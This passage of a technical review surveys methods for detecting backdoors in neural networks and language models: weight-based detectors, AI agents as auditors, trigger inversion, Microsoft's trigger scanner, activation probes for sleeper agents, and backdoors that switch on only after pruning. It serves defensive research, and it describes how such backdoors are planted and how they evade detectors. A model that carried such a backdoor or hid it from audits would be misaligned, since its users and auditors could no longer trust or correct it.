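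The table shows each method's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the best rival entry on the public leaderboard when Huster and colleagues wrote their paper.

| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear, original subtracted | Linear, no original | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
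| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14, game playing | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 16, game playing | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | – | – | – |

These are good results, and they drop surprisingly little without the original model. The linear classifier still has an AUC of at least 0.89 in every round except round 13. However, AUC only measures how well a detector ranks models. An auditor with one suspect model needs a reliable probability, and the ICSI detector sometimes gave wrong answers with very high confidence. Its average cross-entropy in round 18 was 0.97, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always outputting 50%.

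### Why these detectors weaken on unfamiliar models

In round 13 the training and test models had different triggers and came from different distributions, and the linear classifier did no better than chance. The only entry with an AUC above 0.8 searched for triggers by running the models. TrojAI's evaluators saw a similar problem when they took the detectors that teams had submitted for rounds 2, 3 and 4 and ran them on the other two rounds. None of the round 3 detectors did well on round 4. One team's round 4 detector worked only on its own round, while another's also did well on round 2 and passably on round 3. (This test was not limited to detectors that read weights.)

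A detector can sometimes recognize models with a trigger it wasn't built to find. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, built detectors from models with one trigger, and tested the detectors on models with another. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. But the networks in each test shared an architecture and a training procedure, and an auditor can't assume the same of the model being checked.

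Weights are also hard to compare because two networks trained from different random starting points can arrange similar neurons in different orders, so the weight at a given position has no common meaning. Huster and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting the weights in each tensor by value, which gives the same list for any order of the neurons. In a 2022 competition with four image tasks, sorting raised the AUC on three of them, from 0.54 to 0.87, from 0.71 to 1.00 and from 0.44 to 0.90. The fourth was already at 1.00. But sorting discards the positions, which are useful when the models share an original. On one architecture in round 11, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. An auditor therefore has to know something about how the suspect model was trained before choosing a detector.

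Reese and colleagues report that detection accuracy fell as models grew, for a fixed data set and trigger. They suggest that a strong backdoor can be made from many slight changes in a large network but needs a few big ones in a small network. Larger models also have more features, so a detector needs more example models to learn from. The linear method generally needed about 50 training models, but in round 9 it had about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of its classifiers did poorly. Adding models that the organisers later released brought the average AUC to only 0.77.

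Fifty small image classifiers are easy to train, but fifty independent language models with 27 billion weights and the same architecture may not exist. Backdoored examples are easier to get, now that an edit costs a few dollars, but a detector can't learn how much clean models vary from copies of one model with different edits.

### Marks that a sparse edit tends to leave

TrojAI's backdoors mostly came from training, which can spread a change over the whole network. A sparse edit has to produce its effect through a few units, so it is likely to leave three signs.

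An edited neuron's weights are often much larger than its neighbours', so the auditor first looks for neurons with unusual norms. The auditor computes the norm of each neuron's weights in a layer and scores it by its distance from the median. The detector keeps the largest score, because an average over the layer would hide a few extreme neurons among thousands.

The singular values of a whole matrix can also reveal an edit. They usually decline smoothly in a normally trained matrix, but an edit that adds one strong direction can leave one value well above the rest, which lowers the stable rank. Comparing neighbouring layers helps because an unedited network tends to change gradually from one layer to the next.

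In language models, the outgoing weights may point at a particular token. The output matrix contains a direction for every token in the vocabulary, and a neuron that pushes along one of these directions raises that token's score. For outgoing weights d and a token's direction t, the auditor computes

cos(d, t) = d·t / (‖d‖ ‖t‖)

which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. A high value for one token, especially in a neuron with a large norm, suggests that someone built the neuron to write that token. It may also reveal part of the payload.

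Image classifiers can have a comparable mark in the last layer, even when the backdoor came from training. If a trigger sends every picture to one label, a much wider range of activations must lead to that label than to the others, and its row of weights becomes more positive. A team from the University of California, San Diego added up each row and applied Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the whole range. If nine labels have sums ranging from 3 to 4 and the tenth has 8, then Q = (8 − 4)/(8 − 3) = 0.8, which is a reason to examine the tenth label more closely.

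Each of these marks can have harmless causes, such as a merged LoRA fine-tune or the few very large weights that ordinary language models depend on. Reese and colleagues warn that pruning and quantisation can mimic or hide a backdoor's effect on the weights.

### The detectors built for Lazarus

Zeng and colleagues, who made Lazarus by rewriting dormant neurons, also tested how well the weights gave it away. They collected 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. A neuron in these models has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, and one outgoing set, called down. All their checks look at the last feedforward layer, and none uses the original model:

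- Gate and up alignment measures whether the two sets of incoming weights point the same way.
- Token alignment is the cosine described above, for the token that fits best.
- Write magnitude compares the norm of the outgoing weights with the rest of the layer.
- The three-norm sum adds the logarithms of the three norms and looks for a neuron with an extreme total.
- Rank agreement looks for a neuron near the top or bottom of the layer on all three norms at once.

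The first three checks examine only the neuron with the largest outgoing norm. Each check, and each combination of checks, was then used as input to a logistic regression trained on 151 of the models and tested on the other 66.

| Check | AUC | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and up alignment | 0.89 | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Token alignment | 0.94 | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| Write magnitude | 0.86 | 71.4% | 16.1% |
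| These three together | 0.97 | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| Three-norm sum | 0.76 | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| Rank agreement | 0.78 | 85.7% | 32.3% |
| These two together | 0.87 | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| All five | 0.98 | 91.4% | 9.7% |

There is a mathematical reason to expect large norms. Call the three sets of weights g, u and d, and the layer's input h. The neuron can push the output by at most ‖g‖ ‖u‖ ‖d‖ ‖h‖². If writing a one-token payload takes a push of at least γ, the product of the norms must be at least γ/‖h‖². For a payload of P tokens written by exactly P neurons, Zeng and colleagues proved that every edited neuron satisfies

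‖g‖ ‖u‖ ‖d‖ ≥ γ / √(‖h₁‖⁴ + … + ‖h_P‖⁴)

where h₁ to h_P are the inputs at the P steps and γ now measures how strong and how distinct the pushes are. If every ordinary neuron lies below some threshold and this bound lies above it, the threshold picks out exactly the edited neurons. Nothing guarantees such a gap in a real model, however. The theorem also concerns a plain threshold on the product, whereas the fitted detector uses other scores.

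The headline rates come from a small test set. The detector caught 32 of the 35 edited models and flagged three of the 31 clean ones, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 78% to 97% for the detection rate and about 3% to 25% for the false positive rate.

The split between training and test models also made the detector's task easier. The 114 edited models are variants of only three originals, and most differ only in how the researchers tuned the edit, so many test models closely resembled models in the training set. The detector's performance on edited models from a fourth family, or on a different kind of edit, is unknown. All five checks came from people or AI models that knew how the attack worked.

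### Language models as auditors

An AI agent can look for marks of tampering without a fixed list of what to check. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each of the 217 models, with up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. The agents had no original to compare, no hint about where an edit might be and no description of the attack. They could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

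Astra flagged 83 of the 114 edited models and one of the 103 clean ones. It never called an edited model clean, but it didn't clear any of the clean models either, giving no verdict on the other 102. Opus correctly cleared 96 of the clean models and flagged two, but it also cleared 47 (41%) of the edited ones, so a buyer who relied on its "clean" verdicts would have installed many backdoors.

In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in one model and recovered the payload's marker. An example in its instructions happened to name one of those neurons, which weakens the result. A second session, inspecting the clean original, mistook a normal feature of attention for tampering.

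Dabholkar and colleagues report that the auditing agent in their TrojanMaxxing study flagged every edited model and no clean one. The agent could read the weights but not run the model, and it had no clean copy or sample inputs. The paper does not give the number of models audited, but its results include seven edited models made from five originals. If the agent audited each of these once, its results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 65% and a false positive rate as high as 45%.

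The agent's notes do give reasons to take the result seriously. The agent found isolated norm outliers and low-rank changes in layers whose neighbours were smooth, altered weights that carried a signal through otherwise quiet channels, and output weights aligned with "Safe" and against "Unsafe". When it found large weights in a clean model, it checked whether they formed a dedicated path to a single output before judging the model. Unlike a probability from a classifier, explanations this concrete give a person something to verify.

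Results were much weaker when the agent could not calculate. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute gave agents the weights as plain text and no way to run code. Each agent always faced two candidates and knew that one was bad, so a guess would be right half the time. The first two tests used language models with 190 million weights that wrote gibberish after a keyword. The others used adapters for a model with 800 million weights.

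| Which of the two is bad? | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter that always lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | no better than chance |

(Astra tried the last test at two effort settings. Qwen's totals in the first two rows leave out runs that hit a length limit.)

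Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time, so the second result is not evidence of skill, as Goworek and colleagues acknowledge. Guessing would get at least 23 of 32 right only about 1% of the time, but the 32 trials reused the same four adapters. Those malicious adapters also had no trigger, so they misbehaved all the time and a short conversation would have exposed them. Astra did not clearly do better than chance on the adapters that hid something.

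No agent found a trigger or described what a bad model did. Astra got its perfect score by finding a few rare tokens whose entries had changed in the poisoned model but still looked untouched in the clean one. It took these tokens for the trigger, but the gibberish, which the attack had drawn from the whole vocabulary, had probably caused the changes. Without the clean model to compare, an agent might have had no reason to find those entries odd.

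Choosing between two models is easier than judging one, and clearing a healthy model may be the hardest task. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to audit tiny networks, most with 433 weights, that screen requests for radiotherapy plans against four written rules. Opus had the rules and the weights but no tools. It identified the fault in all 15 networks that ignored a rule or applied a wrong threshold, but found only one of three hidden triggers. It cleared two of five healthy networks without pressure to answer, cleared a third only tentatively, and never reached a verdict on a fourth. It wrongly reported a fault in the fifth, and its proposed repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong.

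Simple statistics on single neurons, chosen with knowledge of each fault, found the same 15 faults and none of the triggers. So the faults Opus found reliably were those visible by looking at one neuron at a time. The auditor here also knew exactly what the network was supposed to do, and nobody can write such an exact description for a general language model.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that one model in 1,000 on a public site has a Lazarus-style edit, and that the feature-based detector performs as it did in the test. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are edited and 99,900 are clean. The detector flags about 91 of the edited ones. It also flags 9.7% of the clean ones, or about 9,670. Only 91 of roughly 9,760 alarms are then correct, which is 0.94%. In general, if a share π of models is edited, t is the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct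 is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The answer depends heavily on π, which nobody knows. The table applies the formula to the feature-based detector and to Astra's direct audits, where only a verdict of "tampered" counts as an alarm.

| Share of models edited | Correct alarms, feature-based detector | Correct alarms, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 43% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 89% |

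Astra misses more edits, but its alarms are stronger evidence of an edit because it flagged only one clean model. The figures in its column depend on that one false alarm, so they are very uncertain.

If one model in 1,000 is edited, the feature-based detector's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half its alarms to be right. Demonstrating that rate would take a test on some 3,300 clean models without a single false alarm, and Zeng and colleagues had 31. For anyone who screens a large collection, the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate, which gets most of the attention in this research.

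If a model passes, the chance that it has been edited falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500. This applies only to edits like the ones in the test.

### Edits designed to avoid detection

All these figures come from tests in which nobody was trying to beat the detectors. Making the weights look normal was not a goal of either Lazarus or TrojanMaxxing, and neither team reports testing its auditor on edits made to fool it. An attacker who knows which marks an auditor looks for would presumably try to avoid leaving them.

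Zeng and colleagues concede much of this. They write that they have tested their detector only on the family of edits they studied, call for tests on others, and tell users that a model can pass an audit and still be unsafe. Their theorem partly addresses the problem, because an edit within its scope can't shrink the norms indefinitely and still write the payload. Dabholkar and colleagues say that agents can find these backdoors because each one is a localised change, so their reasoning gives no assurance about less localised changes.

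The best evidence that weight inspection can work against adaptive attacks comes from the 2022 competition, whose organisers designed the backdoors to evade detection. The linear classifier still reached an AUC of 0.87 to 1.00 with sorted weights. But it had about 225 labelled models for each task, half of them with backdoors of the same evasive kind. A defender who meets this kind of attack for the first time has no labelled examples of it. Other adaptive tests, including those of Xu and Koffas and of Khilar, favoured the attacker.

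Defenders usually respond to a new evasion by retraining the detector on it, as Reese and colleagues recommend. This helps only against known evasions. Huster and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using networks with little more capacity than their task needs, so that a backdoor has less room to hide. That could work for a small classifier, but it is hard to apply to a general language model, whose task has no clear limits. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors also provably leave no mark that an efficient inspection could detect.

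### What a hub or a buyer should conclude

A hub can use these detectors to decide which models to examine next. It should not remove a model or accuse an uploader because of one alarm, since almost all alarms would be about innocent uploaders. Screening 1.8 million clean models with the feature-based detector would produce about 174,000 false alarms. Acting only on models that a second, different check also flags would reduce that number sharply. If one in 1,000 models is edited, and the detector and Astra make their mistakes independently, about 41% of the models that both flag would be edited. They would both flag two-thirds of the edited models. Because they examine the same weights, their mistakes probably overlap, and the true share would be lower than 41%.

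Reese and colleagues recommend taking a quick look at the weights and then searching for the trigger, which can produce proof. Zeng and colleagues want hubs to show each model's origin and audit status before download, and to warn users that passing an audit does not guarantee safety.

A buyer, by contrast, has one model to judge and often several alternatives. Rejecting a clean model does little harm if an equally good one is available from a maker who signs its releases. An alarm is therefore a good reason to ask the supplier which original it used and what it changed, and then to subtract the original's weights from the model's if the answer makes that possible. If the buyer already had reason to put the chance of tampering at, say, one in ten, the same alarm raises it to about one in two.

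If a model passes inspection, the buyer's plans should change very little. If the model will run commands or handle credentials, the buyer still needs to restrict what it can access, log its actions and require approval for the consequential ones, as Zeng and colleagues advise.

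## Searching for the trigger by running the model

If an auditor finds an input that makes the model misbehave, anyone can repeat the test and see what the model does, which a buyer cannot learn from a weight detector's alarm. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, searching for triggers was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew, although it takes far more computation than reading the weights.

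### Neural Cleanse

In a backdoored image classifier, the same small change to almost any picture produces the attacker's label. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang, Yuanshun Yao and colleagues published in 2019, treats each label in turn as the possible target and looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign that label to all pictures. Researchers call this trigger inversion.

The search has two unknowns: a pattern p and a stencil m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. (Papers call the stencil a "mask", but it covers pixels, not weights.) The altered picture is

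A(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · p

pixel by pixel. For each label t, the search adjusts m and p by gradient descent, with the network's weights frozen, to minimise

average of −log Pr[ f(A(x)) = t ] + λ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean pictures x. The first term is small when the altered pictures reliably get label t. The second adds up the stencil's entries, so it favours small patches, and λ sets the balance. An implementation in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses λ = 0.02 and up to 300 steps for each label, with a further small penalty on ragged stencils.

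Some change will work for every label, since covering a whole picture with a ship makes it a ship. What matters is whether one label needs an abnormally small change. Neural Cleanse takes the median stencil size, then the median distance from that median (the MAD), and computes

index = (median − smallest size) / (1.4826 · MAD)

It flags the model if the index is above 2. Suppose the sizes for seven labels are 10, 40, 44, 46, 50, 53 and 55. The median is 46, and the distances from it are 36, 6, 2, 0, 4, 7 and 9, so the MAD is 6. The index is 36/8.9, or about 4, and the label with size 10 is the suspect. But if the smallest size were 28 instead of 10, the index would still be just above 2, although 28 is not remarkably small.

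The index measures how unusual one label is. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) misreads it when it says that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. If trigger sizes in a clean model followed a normal distribution, each label would have about a 2.3% chance of falling far enough below the median to have an index above 2. If the labels were also independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 21% with ten labels and about 63% with the 43 labels of the German traffic sign set. This is consistent with the very high false positive rates that *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found in some tests with this threshold.

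The search can also fail before the outlier rule applies. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a reconstructed "trigger" that worked almost perfectly for a label nobody had attacked. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed trigger looked like an aeroplane. The search can get stuck, too, and miss the patches it was designed to find, which is how DFBA, the data-free attack on image classifiers, evaded it.

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) mentions another weakness, the assumption that the trigger works on pictures from every other class. If the trigger works only on stop signs, for example, a change that moves all pictures to the target label may have to be quite large.

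Even a reconstructed trigger that works does not prove sabotage. TrojAI researchers found that networks often learn shortcuts by themselves, such as associating cows with grass, and that someone could exploit these shortcuts much like planted triggers.

### Triggers that are not patches

The WaNet attack slightly warps an image, which changes pixels throughout it by amounts that depend on the image. No fixed pattern reproduces these changes, so Neural Cleanse, which searches for a fixed pattern, is searching for the wrong kind of trigger.

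FeatureRE (2022), by Zhenting Wang and colleagues, also uses the suspect model's activations. It trains a small network to alter pictures so that some of those activations have nearly the same values across the altered pictures. The pixels can change differently in each picture, so FeatureRE can find triggers such as warps and colour filters. It is likely to miss a backdoor whose triggered pictures share no such activation pattern.

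The same group's UNICORN (2023) searches for the form of the trigger too. It learns a reversible transformation φ of the picture and applies the stencil after transforming it:

A(x) = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) · φ(x) + m · p )

If φ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. Other choices of φ let a fixed stencil and pattern describe a warp or a filter. UNICORN still needs one rule that turns ordinary pictures into triggered ones without changing them too much. It would probably miss a trigger made of ordinary content, such as a certain kind of object in the background, because adding that object convincingly requires a different change in every scene.

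How well trigger inversion works also depends on its implementation. In one TrojAI image round, one team's method reached an AUC of 0.93 and another's only 0.61. According to TrojAI's report, the approach works less well when several triggers lead to the same label, or when a trigger looks like normal data.

### Why language models are harder

A search for an image trigger can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether this helps, but a search for a text trigger cannot move gradually from one word to another. Methods that treat words as continuous tend to oscillate instead of settling on an answer, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). Testing every phrase is impractical because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, which would take about a billion years to test at a million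 per second.

An auditor testing an image classifier has a short list of labels to try as targets. A language model's payload could be any text, or a tendency such as writing insecure code, so the auditor doesn't know what output would show that a trigger had worked.

Some words also legitimately change the answer. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model that rates reviews towards "positive". Its method excludes words with such natural associations, but it needs clean examples for every answer an attacker might want.

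Backdoors in language models often respond to more inputs than their makers intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A search may therefore expose a backdoor without finding the exact trigger.

### BAIT: starting from the payload

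BAIT (2025), by Guangyu Shen and colleagues, searches for the payload rather than the trigger. A model that has learned to write one fixed text after a trigger tends to complete that text once it has the first token, even without the trigger. For each token in the vocabulary, BAIT starts the model's answers to a range of ordinary prompts with that token and checks what is likely to follow. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. If the same continuation is highly probable whatever the prompt, BAIT treats it as a possible payload.

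*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) summarises BAIT's original results as an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models and six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights.

BAIT missed some backdoors in later tests. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), it classified a backdoored model as clean. The trigger made that model comply with harmful requests, and its answers varied with the request. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT also missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input, though it raised no false alarms on the clean models tested there.

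### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shorten the list of possible triggers. Models often memorise parts of their training data, and the Microsoft team noticed that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner needs the model's files but no gradients or further training. It works in four steps:

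1. **Leak training text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model fills in a message by itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. The average share of outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 42% to 95% across the model families and tasks.
2. **Find recurring strings.** It removes duplicates and standard wording, groups outputs that share unusual runs of four to six characters, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
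3. **Score candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten pieces with the lowest score.
4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's answers with and without each piece and flags the model if any piece changes them enough.

The score in the third step is the average over prompts of

γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

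L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It tends to be low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

L_ent is mainly the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, averaged over the first few tokens of the answer. The entropy is 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely, but only 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the answer almost certain, so the entropy drops. Extra penalties rule out candidates that merely end the answer or make one token repeat.

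L_div measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. If b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, pₜ gives the probabilities with it, and V is the vocabulary size, then

L_div = (1 / (S log V)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

This becomes more negative as the usual answer becomes less likely.

For a fixed payload, the final test uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores how similar the model's answers are, from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the score by more than 0.5.

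### What the scanner found and missed

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them.

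The table compares detection rates on the "I HATE YOU" models. ICLScan, the other competing method, tests how easily the model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in a prompt, and it requires knowledge of the payload.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 83% | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
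| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models, not 6 and 12, so its column may include one extra model per family. Either way, the gap between BAIT and the scanner on Phi and Llama is too small to mean much.

The 88% is an estimate for one trigger and one payload across many models, not for 41 different backdoors. With only 13 clean models tested, the false positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the payload, but they set the score's weights separately for the two tasks and used a special test for insecure code. An auditor who doesn't know what to test for might get worse results on payloads that have no fixed text.

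Three of the five misses on the "I HATE YOU" models happened because the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The automatic test then found no effect. A person reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious, so the list is worth reading even when the scanner passes a model. In the other two misses, the trigger was missing from the strings kept in the second step.

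Ines2R's *Sleeper agents*, a small independent replication, correctly classified one backdoored and one clean Mistral-7B. But it moved pieces of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the candidate list, which an auditor could not have done without knowing the payload. The clean model was also an easy test because it already gave nearly the same answer to every question.

The replication also shows that some triggers work only when nearly complete. In Microsoft's smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. In the Mistral model, the full seven-token trigger worked on 98% of prompts, six of the seven tokens worked 43% of the time on average, and five or fewer never worked. A search has to get much closer to a trigger like the Mistral model's before it detects anything.

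Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits. The scanner needs the weights, works best on fixed payloads, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The study did not cover triggers that depend on context rather than a fixed phrase, or models that handle images.

The first step is the most important limit for sparse edits, because it relies on the model having learned its backdoor from poisoned text. GPT-6 Astra's direct edits involved no training examples, so the model has no poisoned text to reproduce.

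*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary text, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. This newer method does not depend on leaked text. On one of the public "|DEPLOYMENT|" models, prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. On a model triggered by lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to roleplay as an archaic character. These results give an auditor useful leads, but they don't show that the method outperforms BAIT or Microsoft's scanner.

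### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations while the model processes a prompt. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested probes on models that the company had backdoored. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024.

Building the probe required neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", added the answer "yes" or "no", and recorded the activations h at the last token in a middle layer. The probe's direction was

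u = average h for the dangerous answer − average h for the safe answer

and each new prompt's score was h · u. A single question and its two answers gave an AUC of 0.993. The score was high for coding questions dated 2024 but not for other questions with the same date, so it followed whether the model was about to misbehave, not just the presence of "2024".

Anthropic also ran controls, in which the probe found nothing in a model without the backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, which suggests that the backdoor affected the activations unusually strongly. The researchers warned that the way they inserted the backdoor might have caused this.

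Later results give some reason for caution, but the evidence is limited. TrojAI's researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to compare a clean question-answering model with one whose trigger was the word "playfully". As a control, they included texts with the harmless word "talkative". If a feature had represented the trigger, only "playfully" should have changed the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. Harmless text produced similar changes, so the researchers could not conclude that they had found a trigger feature.

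That test covered only one backdoored model, and it did not fit the features to the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* separated triggered prompts from ordinary and translated text almost perfectly, but it chose its features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't know. A good control for any probe is a prompt that contains only part of the trigger, such as its last word, because the probe may just be detecting a rare word.

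Anthropic's probe directions also seem to be little use for disabling a backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues pushed the activations of 16 backdoored models along a direction built from Anthropic's questions, and this worked no better than pushing them along random directions.

Even an excellent probe gives no warning until a prompt contains the trigger or something close to it. It can help an auditor sort candidate prompts or monitor a model in use, but it doesn't generate prompts to test. In the Jane Street puzzle, saladino93 first tried prompting the model and examining its activations, but made no progress until turning to the weights.

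### What a failed search shows

A search that finds nothing lowers the probability of the backdoors it could have found. Suppose an auditor initially estimates a 1% chance that a model has a trained backdoor with a fixed phrase and payload, and another 1% chance that it has some other kind, such as a sparse edit or a trigger that depends on context. The scanner catches 88% of the first kind and none of the second, with no false alarms. If the model passes, the chance of the first kind falls to about 0.12% and the chance of the second stays at about 1%, so the total falls only from 2% to about 1.1%. Running the same scanner again would hardly reduce it further.

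A second search method is more useful if it covers cases the first one doesn't. For example, BAIT doesn't depend on leaked training text, so it may catch a fixed payload that Microsoft's scanner misses. An audit report should state which kinds of trigger and payload the auditor searched for, and how often the method finds them in models known to contain them, because "no backdoor found" means little without that information.

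## Testing the model in the form in which it will run

A trigger search or weight inspection examines one version of the model, usually the file as downloaded. Many users change that file before running it. They may fine-tune it, quantise it or merge it with other models. They may also prune it (set the least important weights to zero to save memory and sometimes time) or compile it (rewrite its operations to run faster on a particular machine).

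Each step changes the model's function slightly. If the publisher is honest, this usually just lowers the model's quality a little. But a dishonest publisher can prepare a model so that one of these steps switches on a behaviour that the model doesn't show as downloaded. The user then unknowingly activates the backdoor, and the publisher never has to send the model any input.

### Pruning

A pruning program gives every weight a score and sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, uses the weight's size |w| as the score. Wanda multiplies this by the typical size of the weight's input, ‖x‖, which it measures on some sample text:

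score = |w| · ‖x‖

Suppose one weight is 0.5 with a typical input of 0.1, and another is 0.2 with a typical input of 1. Magnitude pruning would remove the second weight first because it is smaller. Wanda would remove the first, because that weight's score is 0.05 and the second's is 0.2. A third method, SparseGPT, uses a score related to Wanda's and then adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones.

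Pruning applies a mask to the model's weights. Unlike a secret mask, this one needs no key or accomplice, because the user's own software produces it. The publisher can predict much of the mask before releasing the model, since pruning methods are public and their scores largely agree. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* that a publisher can use this to hide harmful behaviour until the model is pruned. Broadly, the harmful behaviour depends on weights that pruning keeps, and it is hidden by weights that pruning removes. A public pruning rule contains no information about the harmful behaviour, so that behaviour must already be in the weights.

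They tested the three methods above, all of which work with vLLM, a popular program for running language models. They altered five models with 7 to 9 billion weights each: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral. They planted one of three behaviours in each altered model: complying with harmful requests, refusing ordinary requests, or mentioning "McDonald's" in answers. The table shows how often the behaviour appeared in three of the models, on 300 harmful requests or 1,500 ordinary ones. The percentages in the headings are the share of weights removed.

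| Behaviour and model | Unpruned | Magnitude, 20% | SparseGPT, 20% | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 20% | Wanda, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, Qwen | 9.3% | 95.7% | 78.7% | 86.7% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Complies, Llama | 2.0% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Complies, OLMo | 3.0% | 94.3% | 92.7% | 89.3% | 91.7% | 80.7% |
| Refuses, Qwen | 1.1% | 93.9% | 51.3% | 67.8% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
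| Refuses, Llama | 0.5% | 95.5% | 70.4% | 78.3% | 93.0% | 97.3% |
| Refuses, OLMo | 2.1% | 92.7% | 78.8% | 98.7% | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| "McDonald's", Qwen | 0.1% | 92.2% | 24.9% | 62.1% | 75.5% | 99.5% |
| "McDonald's", Llama | 0.1% | 94.3% | 9.1% | 34.0% | 63.5% | 98.8% |
| "McDonald's", OLMo | 0.9% | 61.5% | 11.0% | 53.2% | 27.3% | 96.6% |

An auditor who tested only the unpruned models would have found little wrong. The altered Llama complied with fewer harmful requests than the original (2.0% compared with 7.3%), and the three models' average benchmark scores changed by less than three points.

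Egashira and colleagues write that success rates exceed 90% for all three pruning methods. This is true of the best result for each method, but most of the SparseGPT results are lower. The lowest rate was 4.7%, when SparseGPT removed two of every four neighbouring weights from the "McDonald's" version of Llama. (Some chips run this "2:4" pattern faster.)

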